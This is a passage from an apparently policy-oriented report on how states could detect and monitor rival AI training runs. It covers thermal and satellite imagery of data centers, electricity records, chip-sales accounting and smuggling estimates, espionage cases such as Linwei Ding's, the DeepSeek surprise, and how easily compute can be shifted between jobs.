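A thermal image can show whether a site's cooling equipment is giving off heat. In *Thermal Confirms Load at Microsoft's Fairwater MKE04* (2026), SynMax, a company that sells monitoring of energy projects and data centers, describes a drone flight over Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin on August 20, 2026. At a 72-megawatt hall, some sections of the cooling equipment were clearly warm while others were close to air temperature. SynMax concluded that the hall was running, but not at full load. A commercial database still listed it as under construction, although Microsoft had announced in June that the facility was fully operational.

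A 42-megawatt hall next to it, which Microsoft also described as operational, gave no strong thermal signal. SynMax attributes this to cooling units on the sides of the building, which are hard to measure from above. An analyst with only the thermal image might have thought the hall was idle. The midday sun also heated the concrete and idle equipment, which made the warm coils stand out less. SynMax does not estimate either hall's load in megawatts, so the flight is better evidence that a site was running than of how much power it was drawing.

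An attacker would usually have to rely on satellites to observe a rival's territory. The British company SatVu says its 3.5-meter-resolution thermal images can show when a data center starts operating and which parts are under load. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) calls such heat signatures "objective, timestamped proof", but doesn't compare them with metered power. SatVu also promises round-the-clock monitoring in any weather, even though thick cloud blocks infrared light.

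SatVu published these claims in January 2026, when it apparently had no working satellite of its own. According to ESA's *About HotSat-1*, the company's first satellite operated only from June to December 2023, and WMO's *HOTSAT-2* dates the second's launch to March 30, 2026. SatVu's main example, an image of a site in Rockdale, Texas, was therefore probably more than two years old. The new satellite may well deliver what the company promises, but it passes over a given place at around noon and midnight. Noon is a bad time for thermal images, and two fixed times a day are too few to show how a load varies with demand. A government may have better sensors and more satellites.

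Heat released into the sea is harder to measure. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that the new SatVu satellite works in an infrared band unsuitable for measuring absolute sea-surface temperature. The sensors that can measure it have much coarser resolution.

Better thermal cameras would not let analysts tell training from inference, because the water and metal between the chips and the outdoor coils warm and cool too slowly to show swings that last about a second. SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research* says that warm cooling equipment at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was "definitive evidence" of AI work on a particular Nvidia chip. But the chip type came from the developer's announcement, and the same report says that both training and inference produce the heat. The images themselves show only two large buildings with working cooling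 systems. A site that gives off heat may not be running AI at all, and the one in SatVu's Rockdale image is a bitcoin mine.

Ordinary satellite images can also sometimes show that a building is running, as they did at CoreWeave's Virginia site, where fans were turning. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* relied partly on turning fans when it classed a building in Inner Mongolia as operational in August 2026. But the number of turning fans is only a rough guide to load, since it also depends on the weather.

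### Electricity records and similar loads

Utility records are too coarse to show how power draw changes during training, but they could help an attacker find large, steady loads. Many other sites also have such loads. Pilz and Heim estimated that there were 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, with a 70 percent confidence interval. That estimate leaves out many companies' private data centers and Chinese facilities, and it predates much of the AI building boom. For sites above 0.1 megawatts, they estimated 10,000 to 30,000.

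Koopmanschap and Barten note that smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospital and university campuses can, like data centers, draw power day and night. They also cite the US Energy Information Administration's count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, or an average of 75 megawatts each. The largest mines reach 500 megawatts, as much as a very large AI data center.

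Combining the records with images would rule out many of these sites, since a smelter or a hospital does not look much like a data center. Cryptocurrency mines are harder to exclude because they are also buildings full of computers, with substations, cooling equipment and a large, steady output of heat. An analyst with power records, thermal images and photographs could still mistake one for a data center.

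On-site generation makes utility records less complete. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, the Abilene site uses a mix of grid power and its own natural gas plant, while a planned two-gigawatt site in nearby Shackelford County will run on its own gas-fired grid. The local utility's records would understate the load at Abilene and might show almost nothing at Shackelford. On-site plants are becoming more common. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* estimates that another 10 gigawatts could come online in 2027 if every project with a signed tenant kept to its schedule, though it describes that as unlikely. But a gas plant is hard to conceal, because its turbines and exhaust stacks are visible from above and its fuel has to be brought in.

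An attacker who could steal a rival utility's records, through an employee or by breaking into its network, might do better to try the same methods on the data center's operator. The operator's records would show which jobs were running.

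## Chip shipments, smuggling cases and equipment orders

An AI chip creates commercial records before it draws any power. One company makes it, another builds it into a server, and a customer pays for it and takes delivery. Researchers can add up these transactions to estimate how many chips exist and who bought them, without observing any data centers.

### Counting chips at the source

The method works because very few companies can make the chips. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, nearly all of them pass through one manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC, whoever designed them. TSMC also combines each processor with high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that is a chip's most expensive component. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for etching chips. Huawei is the main exception. US export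 controls restricted its access to TSMC, so it gets its Ascend chips, about 6 percent of the world's AI chips in 2025, through a separate manufacturing chain.

Nvidia does not consistently break down its sales by chip, so Epoch AI starts from the company's revenue. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia took in $102.3 billion from computing products for data centers. Epoch AI divides such totals among chip types, using prices and remarks from earnings calls. Separately, it calculates how many wafers and how much packaging and memory those chips would have needed, and compares that with what suppliers could provide at the time. Nvidia could not have shipped a large number of extra chips without extra memory and packaging. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today and will probably remain so for some years.

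Assigning chips to owners involves more judgment. Nvidia has said repeatedly that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's capital spending. For example, it raised Meta's share for 2025 from about 11 to 13 percent because the lower figure did not fit how fast Meta's spending was growing. The evidence for CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, is much better because the company disclosed in a stock-market filing that it had 250,000 chips at the end of 2024. For xAI, Epoch AI used its own estimates of the capacity of the two Colossus sites, so the chip count is not an independent check on those estimates.

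### The unexplained million

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figures to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. Of 20.2 million "chips" worldwide, they count 15.7 million as traced to the company that owns them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers and 3.36 million to everyone else, including smaller known companies. They think much of the 4.5 million could probably be traced too, which would leave on the order of a million unexplained.

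Koopmanschap and Barten's example almost certainly uses H100-equivalents, not chips. Both totals were about 20 million at the end of 2025, but the Chinese share differs depending on the unit. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which relies largely on Epoch AI's data, lists legal Chinese purchases of Nvidia, AMD and Huawei products that add up to about 3.2 million chips. Most were weak by frontier standards, so they come to only 1.16 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.12 million in the example.

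The 15.7 million H100-equivalents belong to just seven companies. Epoch AI credits Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle with 14.3 million, or 71 percent of the world total, and estimates that CoreWeave has 850,000 and xAI 550,000. "Traced" overstates how Epoch AI got most of these figures, since it divided up revenue and did not follow any shipments.

The total is also out of date. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped Google-designed chips equal to 2 million H100s, a tenth of all the computing power sold through 2025. If the world total has grown at the same rate as quarterly sales, it will reach the equivalent of about 50 million H100s at the end of 2026. If a twentieth of that were still unexplained, the gap would equal 2.5 million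 H100s.

The number of chips with no known owner limits the size of any hidden cluster. If it is a million H100-equivalents, a secret cluster built from them can be no larger than that. But a million is about two-thirds of the capacity of Colossus 2 and several times that of Colossus 1, where xAI trained Grok 4, so these chips could equip a few clusters of frontier size. Hundreds of ordinary companies could equally have bought them in small lots, and the accounts don't show which happened.

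The subtraction is also sensitive to small errors. Nvidia supplied about two-thirds of the 20 million, so an error of one percentage point in the share assigned to its big customers would change the remainder by about 130,000 H100-equivalents. Chips that are not yet running complicate the estimate further. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* assumes a three-month delay between sale and operation, and so estimates that only 16 million of the 20 million were running at the end of 2025. The other 4 million would have been in transit, in storage or awaiting installation. Epoch AI's totals leave out smaller Chinese chip designers, such as Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon, whose products ChinaTalk puts at about 200,000 H100-equivalents.

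For an attacker, the most serious weakness is that a hidden cluster may contain only chips whose owners are known. A government could run a secret project on chips that a well-known company had bought openly. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not cover where chips are located, and its separate database of sites covers a little under half of the world's AI computing. The capacity missing from that database is about ten times the capacity with no known owner. Very little of the missing capacity is likely to be secret, but an attacker who knew only the owner would still have to find the building.

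### Estimating how many chips smugglers moved

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Smuggled chips are the best-studied part of the gap between chips sold and chips whose owners are known. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90 percent interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

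Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways. The first looked at diversion, the point at which chips leave legitimate trade. Researchers compiled allegations from indictments and news investigations, covering about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered the total to account for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The median estimate was 530,000.

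The second approach started from the black market inside China. Following an earlier study, the researchers multiplied the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sold. For 2024 they assumed 38 to 150 vendors, most selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. After they added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports, the median estimate was 700,000 chips.

The weakest input to Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI used a median of 25 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be poor models for chip smuggling. The main text gives a range of 10 to 80 percent, but a footnote gives 10 to 60. For the same known cases, a detection rate of 10 percent implies eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80 percent.

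In the earlier study, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a 90 percent interval of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, used that figure as the starting point for its own simulation of 2025. The table gives the medians in H100-equivalents. The yearly medians need not add up to the median for the whole period.

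| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as converted by Epoch AI | 103,000 | not estimated | not estimated | 13,000 to 599,000 (2024 only) |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

Much of the difference comes from assumptions about which chips smugglers carried. Epoch AI assumed a larger share of Nvidia's newest models, each of which counts for more. ChinaTalk treated each of the 140,000 CNAS chips as equal to an H100, although the CNAS estimate included many older and weaker A100s.

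The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, Epoch AI used the CNAS method for half of its own estimate, and all three rely on much the same journalism. A single case can also change an estimate substantially. One large prosecution announced by the US Justice Department raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

### What prosecutors and reporters found

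That prosecution concerned Super Micro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged three men tied to the company, including a co-founder, in March 2026. According to Epoch AI's account of the indictment, the men sold $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that could not store or use so many. Brokers then allegedly sent most of the servers on to China. The indictment identifies $510 million worth that arrived in April and May 2025. Quartz (2026) summarizes other cases, which involve $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, and shipments routed through Malaysia and Thailand.

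The evidence about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, comes from press reports, not criminal charges. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, while Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. The roughly 50,000 missing chips may have gone to China, but nobody has proved it. The global accounts use the same reasoning, but this gap is much more informative because Nvidia counted the chips on site.

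Such investigations can uncover the route, the front companies and the chip models, but the chips' final destination is harder to establish. In one case from investigative reporting, a broker arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese electrical appliance company, an order so large that Nvidia sent staff to make sure the equipment was properly installed. More often, investigators can trace the chips only as far as a broker, because selling restricted chips is legal inside China and American prosecutors have little power there. Many of the sales that reporters documented were also small. Vendors described orders of 200 or 300 chips, and one of 2,000. A smuggled total in the hundreds of thousands therefore does not imply that any one buyer could assemble a frontier cluster.

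Large consignments could matter more. The Super Micro servers contained an estimated 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a significant cluster if they all went to one place. Even then, the buyer would have to keep them working without the manufacturer's help. Tom's Hardware's *US senators want to suspend Nvidia AI chip export licenses to China* quotes Nvidia as saying that it provides no service or support for diverted systems. ChinaTalk considers it an open question how well other engineers could repair them.

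The known cases are a biased sample of smuggling because they came to light when somebody made a mistake, talked to a reporter or attracted an investigator. Super Micro and Megaspeed alone account for almost nine-tenths of the capacity in Epoch AI's list of diversion cases. A careful state-run operation that bought for a single project and never advertised would be much less likely to appear on that list.

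Prosecutions are also slow. About ten months passed between the spring 2025 shipments and the charges, roughly three times as long as GPT-4 took to train. An attacker who waited for an indictment could easily learn about the chips only after the run had finished. But investigators know more than they publish. The Commerce Department had put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to the front company long before the case became public.

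Nvidia may not know where all its chips end up. It often sells through server makers, so a sale could look ordinary in its records even if the finished servers later went to smugglers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence that the company's chips were reaching China illegally, according to Evertiq's *US lawmakers probe Nvidia CEO's statements on chip smuggling* (2026). Reuters reported that the week after the Super Micro charges, two senators asked the Commerce Department to investigate whether Huang's remarks had misled officials deciding on export licenses.

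Seven of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a registry of where chips are. Location checks could back up a registry. A trusted server would send a chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than about 1,500 kilometers away. That could be enough to show that a chip sold to Malaysia was not in northern China, but it would not identify the building. A missing reply would at least alert the seller. But the checks work only on chips designed or updated to respond to them, and China would have no reason to let an American server check Huawei's chips.

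### Company registries and tenders

A data center also leaves records, such as announcements, tenders and the registrations of companies that own or operate it. The largest published attempt to use such records for China is Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025). It found that China had built or announced more than 250 AI data centers by mid-2024, and that 88 of the 856 organizations involved had documented ties to the Chinese military, the defense industry or organizations under US sanctions.

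The figure of 250 comes from an analyst at a research body affiliated with China's industry ministry, who counted centers that were finished or under construction. Strider's own search identified 207, of which 106 were operating at least in part and 101 had only been announced. It looked for Chinese-owned sites that Chinese sources called "intelligence computing centers" or "supercomputing centers" and that authoritative sources linked to machine learning or similar work. Where it could, Strider recorded each site's address, status, planned capacity and the organizations involved. Such a search finds projects that somebody wanted to publicize, often a local government seeking investment, and would miss secret ones.

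Most of the sites also seem too small to matter for frontier training. The study puts their combined planned capacity at more than 750 exaflops, a measure of operations per second. That averages about 4 to 4.5 exaflops per site, depending on which of the study's slightly different site counts is used. If those figures refer to 16-bit arithmetic, which the study often could not establish, the average site would be roughly equal to 4,500 H100s. Many sites would not reach even that size for another five to ten years.

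Strider arrived at 856 organizations by starting with 318 owners, operators and technology suppliers and adding the companies' direct parents. The test for a "tie" was broad. An organization qualified if, for example, it was a registered supplier to the Chinese military or merely a customer of a company on a US restricted list. A link to a parent company also counted. The 88 are therefore organizations that an intelligence service might want to look at, but the figure does not show that all of them, or the data centers they are involved in, do military work.

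Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which produced the study, both have a reason to prefer broad definitions, though this doesn't make the records false. Strider sells intelligence about Chinese organizations, and the study advises companies to monitor Chinese activity almost in real time and to map their ties to the Chinese state. SCSP is a nonprofit that campaigns to strengthen American competitiveness, and the study calls for tighter export controls. Readers also can't easily check the results, because Strider combined public records with proprietary data and supplies the list of sources only on request.

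The individual cases are more useful than the totals. The study found that two state-owned companies and Huawei had jointly set up a roughly $1.5 billion computing center in Chengdu that advertised military applications. It also found that an underwater data center project off Hainan changed ownership in 2024, when one company bought 90 percent of another's subsidiary. Satellite images alone could not have shown either fact.

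### Orders for transformers, chillers and generators

Orders for electrical and cooling equipment might exist before there is anything to photograph. An order for chillers would list the product and its rated capacity, which an analyst would otherwise have to estimate from photographs of the fans. Transformer orders would indicate the most grid power the site could draw, and generator orders would suggest how much of its load the operator wanted to back up.

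Even perfect order records for cooling towers show their rated capacity, not how much of it is used. At Google's Omaha site, such records would have led to the same overestimate of IT power as counting the fans.

The equipment is also common. Koopmanschap and Barten cite US survey data showing that central chillers serve 19 percent of commercial floor space, in buildings such as hospitals, hotels and offices. A large order of cooling towers for a small building would be more unusual. About 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, and a cluster of 10,000 H100s might fit in about 2,000 square meters. Such an order would stand out, at least if the records included the building's size and the real customer. The named buyer may be a contractor or distributor, whose address doesn't show where the equipment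 will end up.

### From a delivery to a training run

A shipping record can, at best, identify the chips inside a site, which images cannot do. It would give the chip model, the quantity, the buyer, the date and perhaps the address. With a genuine delivery list for Huawei's Wuhu site, Epoch AI would not have had to guess which chips were inside.

A shipment record would not show who was using the chips a year later. The companies that train frontier models mostly rent their chips, so Epoch AI estimates chip use separately from ownership, with wide ranges. A developer that rents chips abroad may not appear in its own country's import records.

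A delivery date limits how early a training run could begin. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave took about three months to put new chips into service in early 2025 and only about five weeks by the end of that year. An attacker who learned that 100,000 chips had arrived in March could reasonably assume that no large run would start on them before April. But Epoch AI also found that developers were still training frontier models on a typical leading chip almost four years after its release, so the run could begin in April or two years later, if it began at all.

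## Human sources, intercepted communications and network intrusion

Delivery records show which chips a developer has, but not what it plans to do with them. A foreign government would have to learn that from the people involved, their communications or the computers where they keep their plans. It would probably need the same sources to learn when a run should finish, what the developer expects the model to be able to do and whether the run succeeded.

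### Who would know

Few people would know all of this.

| Who | What they could reveal | What they might not know |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on the run | Its purpose, expected capability and results so far | Which building the chips are in |
| Cluster operators | Which jobs run where, when they started and how often they fail | What the finished model is for |
| Contractors | What equipment a hall contains and when it will open | What the computers will work on |
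| Senior managers | Priorities, budgets and planned dates | Problems that staff have not yet reported |
| Government officials | Whatever the developer has told the government | Whatever it has not |

Government officials may know little about their own country's unreleased models. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, warns that Chinese hackers could end up knowing more about unreleased American models than American national security leaders do. Chinese officials may be better informed about Chinese models because, according to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), leading Chinese AI companies have close ties to the government and must assist it whenever it asks.

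Most of this knowledge goes out of date quickly. If a source's report on GPT-4's training had taken a month to reach decision makers, about a third of the run would have passed. By then the engineers might have moved the job to other chips, restarted it or abandoned it. Access can also end if a source changes teams or the company discovers an intruder in its network.

Engineers can follow some measures of progress during a training run, but they have to test the finished model to learn what it can do, so nobody can report this until late. If the developer kept the model for its own use, outsiders might never find out.

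Internal records have an advantage over informants because employees write them for their own use, not to impress an intelligence officer. A cluster's job schedule would be especially valuable because it would link particular chips to a particular task. Messages between colleagues are also candid, but they are harder to interpret because people use code names and leave out what their team already knows.

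### Spying on American developers

The case examined most closely in court is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During that time Ding was discussing a senior job at one Chinese technology company and was founding another. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The department called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

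Less than seven months after the verdict, on August 20, 2026, the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as saying the evidence merely suggested "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". The theft convictions stood, and Miller (2026) reported a sentence of one day less than a year in prison. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's business network in October and that Ding is appealing.

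The stolen documents described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that coordinates thousands of chips. They would have helped a reader build a similar cluster or understand Google's. But nothing in the department's description suggests they included the schedule or purpose of any particular run.

The case is better evidence of how long an insider can keep copying. The theft went on for almost a year, even though the judge's ruling described it as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Prosecutors did not bring charges until March 2024. A trained agent with the same access could presumably do at least as well, unless Google's security has improved since.

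American and British officials have made much broader accusations, though these are not court findings. In September 2026, US agencies alleged that Chinese AI companies were stealing trade secrets on an "industrial scale", according to Egypt Independent's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* (2026). The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026) reports that the White House had already accused China in April of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract data from American AI systems. Anthropic has said that three Chinese companies sent its Claude models more than 16 million queries to help train their own models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. Distillation is a poor way to follow a rival's training run because the queries reach only models that the rival already offers to users.

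Other accusations concern people, who could reveal more about work in progress. The Korea Daily also reports a claim by Britain's security service, MI5, that a China-linked institution funded British academic research on AI and cybersecurity and quietly passed the findings to Chinese intelligence. MI5 suggested that more than 100 researchers may have contributed without knowing it. At a hearing in April 2026, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University said that the Chinese Communist Party was "tempting or coercing" AI researchers to China, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Taking a Bigger Byte* (2026). Lohn cited the Thousand Talents recruitment program and Operation Fox Hunt, a campaign to make Chinese people abroad return. A researcher who moved to China could describe an American project as it stood when they left.

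The most alarming reports have anonymous sources. *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, by Perrigo in Time magazine, describes a 2025 study by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. Gladstone AI's researchers spoke to national security officials and data center operators, and said they had learned of an attack on a leading American company's AI data center in which the attackers stole intellectual property. The article names neither the company nor the attackers. A former OpenAI researcher also told Gladstone AI about two security flaws that could have let a foreign state steal OpenAI's model weights. OpenAI replied that the claims "appear outdated". Both could be right, since OpenAI may have fixed the flaws in the meantime.

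Someone broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained details of how the company designs its AI systems, according to The Cipher Brief. OpenAI reportedly believed the intruder was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. It is still one of the more relevant breaches for an attacker, because employees are likely to discuss schedules and setbacks in such a system.

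Intelligence agencies can find it hard to tell what ties a person has to a foreign state. According to The Korea Daily, CNN reported that US intelligence agencies disagreed about whether a Chinese national close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was an intelligence officer or an ordinary citizen whom the state had co-opted. Huang disputes that the person was a Chinese asset at all, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

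### Spying on Chinese developers

American agencies say little in public about their own spying, so the public record of it is much thinner. In May 2025 the CIA published two videos in Mandarin inviting Chinese officials to make contact, but these were general appeals that did not mention AI developers. In March 2014 newspapers reported that, according to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, the National Security Agency had gained access to servers at the headquarters of Huawei, now China's leading designer of AI chips. Neither case is evidence that the United States has a source inside a Chinese AI developer today, but the lack of public evidence means little because a well-run operation would leave none.

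AI Frontiers says it is safe to assume that the United States and China monitor each other's AI progress, but that Chinese developers are probably much harder to infiltrate than American ones. China's security services face far fewer legal limits on watching their own citizens. However, leading Chinese companies increasingly publish their models' weights, so foreign analysts can study the finished models without spying.

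China has also made its AI researchers harder to meet abroad. In March 2025 the government reportedly advised AI executives not to travel to the United States because it feared data leaks, technology theft and poaching (The Decoder, *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*). In May 2026 Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported that people doing important AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. It was unclear whether the rule depended on seniority or role (Nusca, 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*). China had also barred the founders of Manus, an AI company that Meta had acquired for $2 billion, from leaving the country.

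The government has officially announced separate rules, which took effect on September 15, 2026. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) reports that they allow exit bans on people suspected of breaking export or technology trade rules, if the breach could endanger "industrial or technological security". The published wording covers only suspects, so the broader approval requirement for AI engineers still rests on Bloomberg's anonymous sources.

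Restricting engineers' travel would deprive a foreign service of chances to approach them at conferences or on holiday. It would do nothing to stop network intrusion, and it might make some engineers resentful and therefore more willing to talk.

### The DeepSeek surprise

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem step by step before it answers. Its results were close to those of OpenAI's o1, then the leading model of this type. A week later, American technology shares fell sharply and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

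According to an assessment quoted in AI Frontiers, senior policymakers in both the Biden and Trump administrations and many leading AI developers said it had surprised them. The assessment inferred that the intelligence agencies "had not gone beyond initial research to provide a warning".

OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan, who worked on the company's relations with military and intelligence officials, gave a more detailed account in June 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025). Before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, her team told senior officials, including some at the National Security Council and the Department of Energy, that the company was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek caught up about five months later. The estimate was therefore correct, but OpenAI had expected another American company to catch up first. Mulligan said that finding out a Chinese company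 had done so was a "jarring moment" for OpenAI, its competitors and the government.

DeepSeek had disclosed its progress publicly. On November 20, 2024, it opened a preview of R1 to the public and published test results comparing it with a preview of o1. On December 26 it released V3, the model on which it built R1. In the accompanying technical report, DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, and put the rental cost of the computing at about $5.6 million. Anyone who followed the company's publications had two months' notice of the reasoning model and almost four weeks' notice of the low training cost.

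The surprise is therefore hard to blame on a failure to collect information, at least about DeepSeek's capabilities. Analysts may have had the publications and missed their implications, or they may have issued a warning that policymakers did not read or take seriously. An official's surprise is weak evidence of which happened, and the agencies' reports are classified. Investors had the same publications and ignored them for a month, which suggests that inattention, both inside and outside government, was a large part of the problem.

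An attacker would have needed to know about DeepSeek's V3 before training finished, but DeepSeek published the details only afterward. The run lasted about two months and, at roughly a kilowatt per chip, drew about 2 megawatts, less than any data center that Clymer's satellite classifier found in Koopmanschap and Barten's sample. To learn about it during training, a foreign agency would probably have needed a source inside DeepSeek or access to its network. Larger runs need buildings that are easier to see, but the purpose of those buildings is no easier to learn, and a secret project would not publish a preview two months ahead.

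### Judging an insider's report

A real insider with good access can still give a wrong report. Ding, for example, told potential investors in China that copying and modifying Google's technology would be enough to build an AI supercomputer. A foreign service hearing those pitches might have reported that a Chinese company was about to match Google's infrastructure. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026), Ding's lawyer told the jury that he "apparently intended to do stuff that he never actually did".

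Some sources invent what they report, as an Iraqi defector did with his claims about mobile weapons laboratories, which helped make the case for war in 2003. Others pass on false information that the rival's security service has planted. AI Frontiers argues that a state would have good reason to make its AI program look less advanced than it is, to avoid sabotage. But a state that wanted to deter its rivals might exaggerate, so an analyst who suspected deception would not know whether the program was more or less advanced than it appeared.

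A source's report is difficult to confirm from outside the project because the most important parts are the hardest to check. Suppose an engineer reports that a building holds 100,000 chips and that a decisive run will finish there in March. Satellite images and shipping records might confirm the building and the approximate number of chips. That would show that the source knows the site, but a planted source would also get those details right. Only other people or documents inside the project could confirm the date and purpose of the run.

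A second source helps only if it is independent of the first. Suppose analysts start with a 10 percent probability that a run is decisive. One source would report a decisive run 80 percent of the time if it were one, and 10 percent of the time if it were not. (These numbers are only an illustration.) After such a report, the probability is

0.1 × 0.8 ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 47 percent.

A second source with the same reliability and separate knowledge would raise the probability from 47 percent to about 88 percent. If the second source had only heard the story from the first, the probability should stay at 47 percent. In a small, secretive project, the few people who know the plan talk mostly to each other, so analysts could easily mistake a repeated rumor for independent confirmation.

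Intercepted messages and copied files avoid some of these problems, but a developer that discovers an intruder can plant false documents. Genuine documents may also be wrong, because even the people training a model can only forecast its capabilities before it is finished.

### Monitoring and theft

Under MAIM, a state relies on espionage to learn when a rival's project has become threatening. AI Frontiers objects that there is "a fine line" between spying to monitor a rival's progress and stealing secrets to get there first. The access needed for one is often useful for the other. An intruder who can read the plan for a training run may also be able to reach the weights. Documents like those Ding took would help an analyst estimate what Google could train, and would also help an engineer copy its systems.

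The same access could also be preparation for an attack. Joseph Lin, chief executive of the technology company Twenty, told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that China treats lasting access to networks as "a form of pre-conflict positioning". A developer that found a foreign intruder could not reliably tell whether the aim was to watch, steal or sabotage, and would be prudent to assume the worst.

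Governments have tried to separate acceptable spying from theft by its purpose. Lohn recalled that a meeting between Presidents Obama and Xi about ten years earlier had raised hopes that China might give up cyber espionage for commercial gain, but Lohn hears less of that optimism now. A promise not to spy for commercial gain is hard to check because it depends on what the spy does with the information. After the Huawei revelations, the US government said that it did not pass foreign companies' secrets to American firms, but Huawei could not verify that.

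Defenders of mutual monitoring can reply that Cold War rivals came to tolerate it. AI Frontiers accepts that the United States and the Soviet Union tacitly gave each other some leeway to spy, which helped keep nuclear deterrence stable, but adds that botched missions sometimes nearly caused dangerous escalation. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the two sides made part of this understanding explicit by promising not to interfere with each other's national technical means of verification.

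That promise protected satellites and other means of watching from a distance. Unlike a photograph of a missile silo, a copy of a model's weights gives its owner the system being spied on. Neither side tolerated spies inside its weapons laboratories, and in 1950 Britain imprisoned the physicist Klaus Fuchs for passing atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. To learn a training run's purpose and schedule, a state would usually have to spy inside the developer, which is much closer to what Fuchs did than to satellite surveillance.

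## How training is run in practice: shared, rented and dispersed computing

A source inside a developer could correctly name the building where a decisive run was under way and still mislead an attacker, because the run might not stay there. Researchers describe compute as fungible, meaning that chips can easily change task, tenant or owner, and a job can move to other chips. A plan to stop a run by disabling one building works only if fungibility is low.

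### Sharing, renting and moving

According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), the company built its Fairwater data centers "with fungibility in mind". Training used to be a single large job, but now also includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the production of synthetic data. A dedicated network joins the sites so Microsoft can distribute these jobs among them.

Developers don't publish their job schedules, so outsiders can't tell how often a frontier cluster changes tasks. A change within hours is plausible, since operators only have to load different software and a different model. Google's researchers evidently expect spare capacity to come and go daily. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which extra chips joined a training run part of the time, to imitate "a day-night cycle of increased availability".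 On that pattern, a cluster could answer users' questions in the afternoon and join a training run by midnight.

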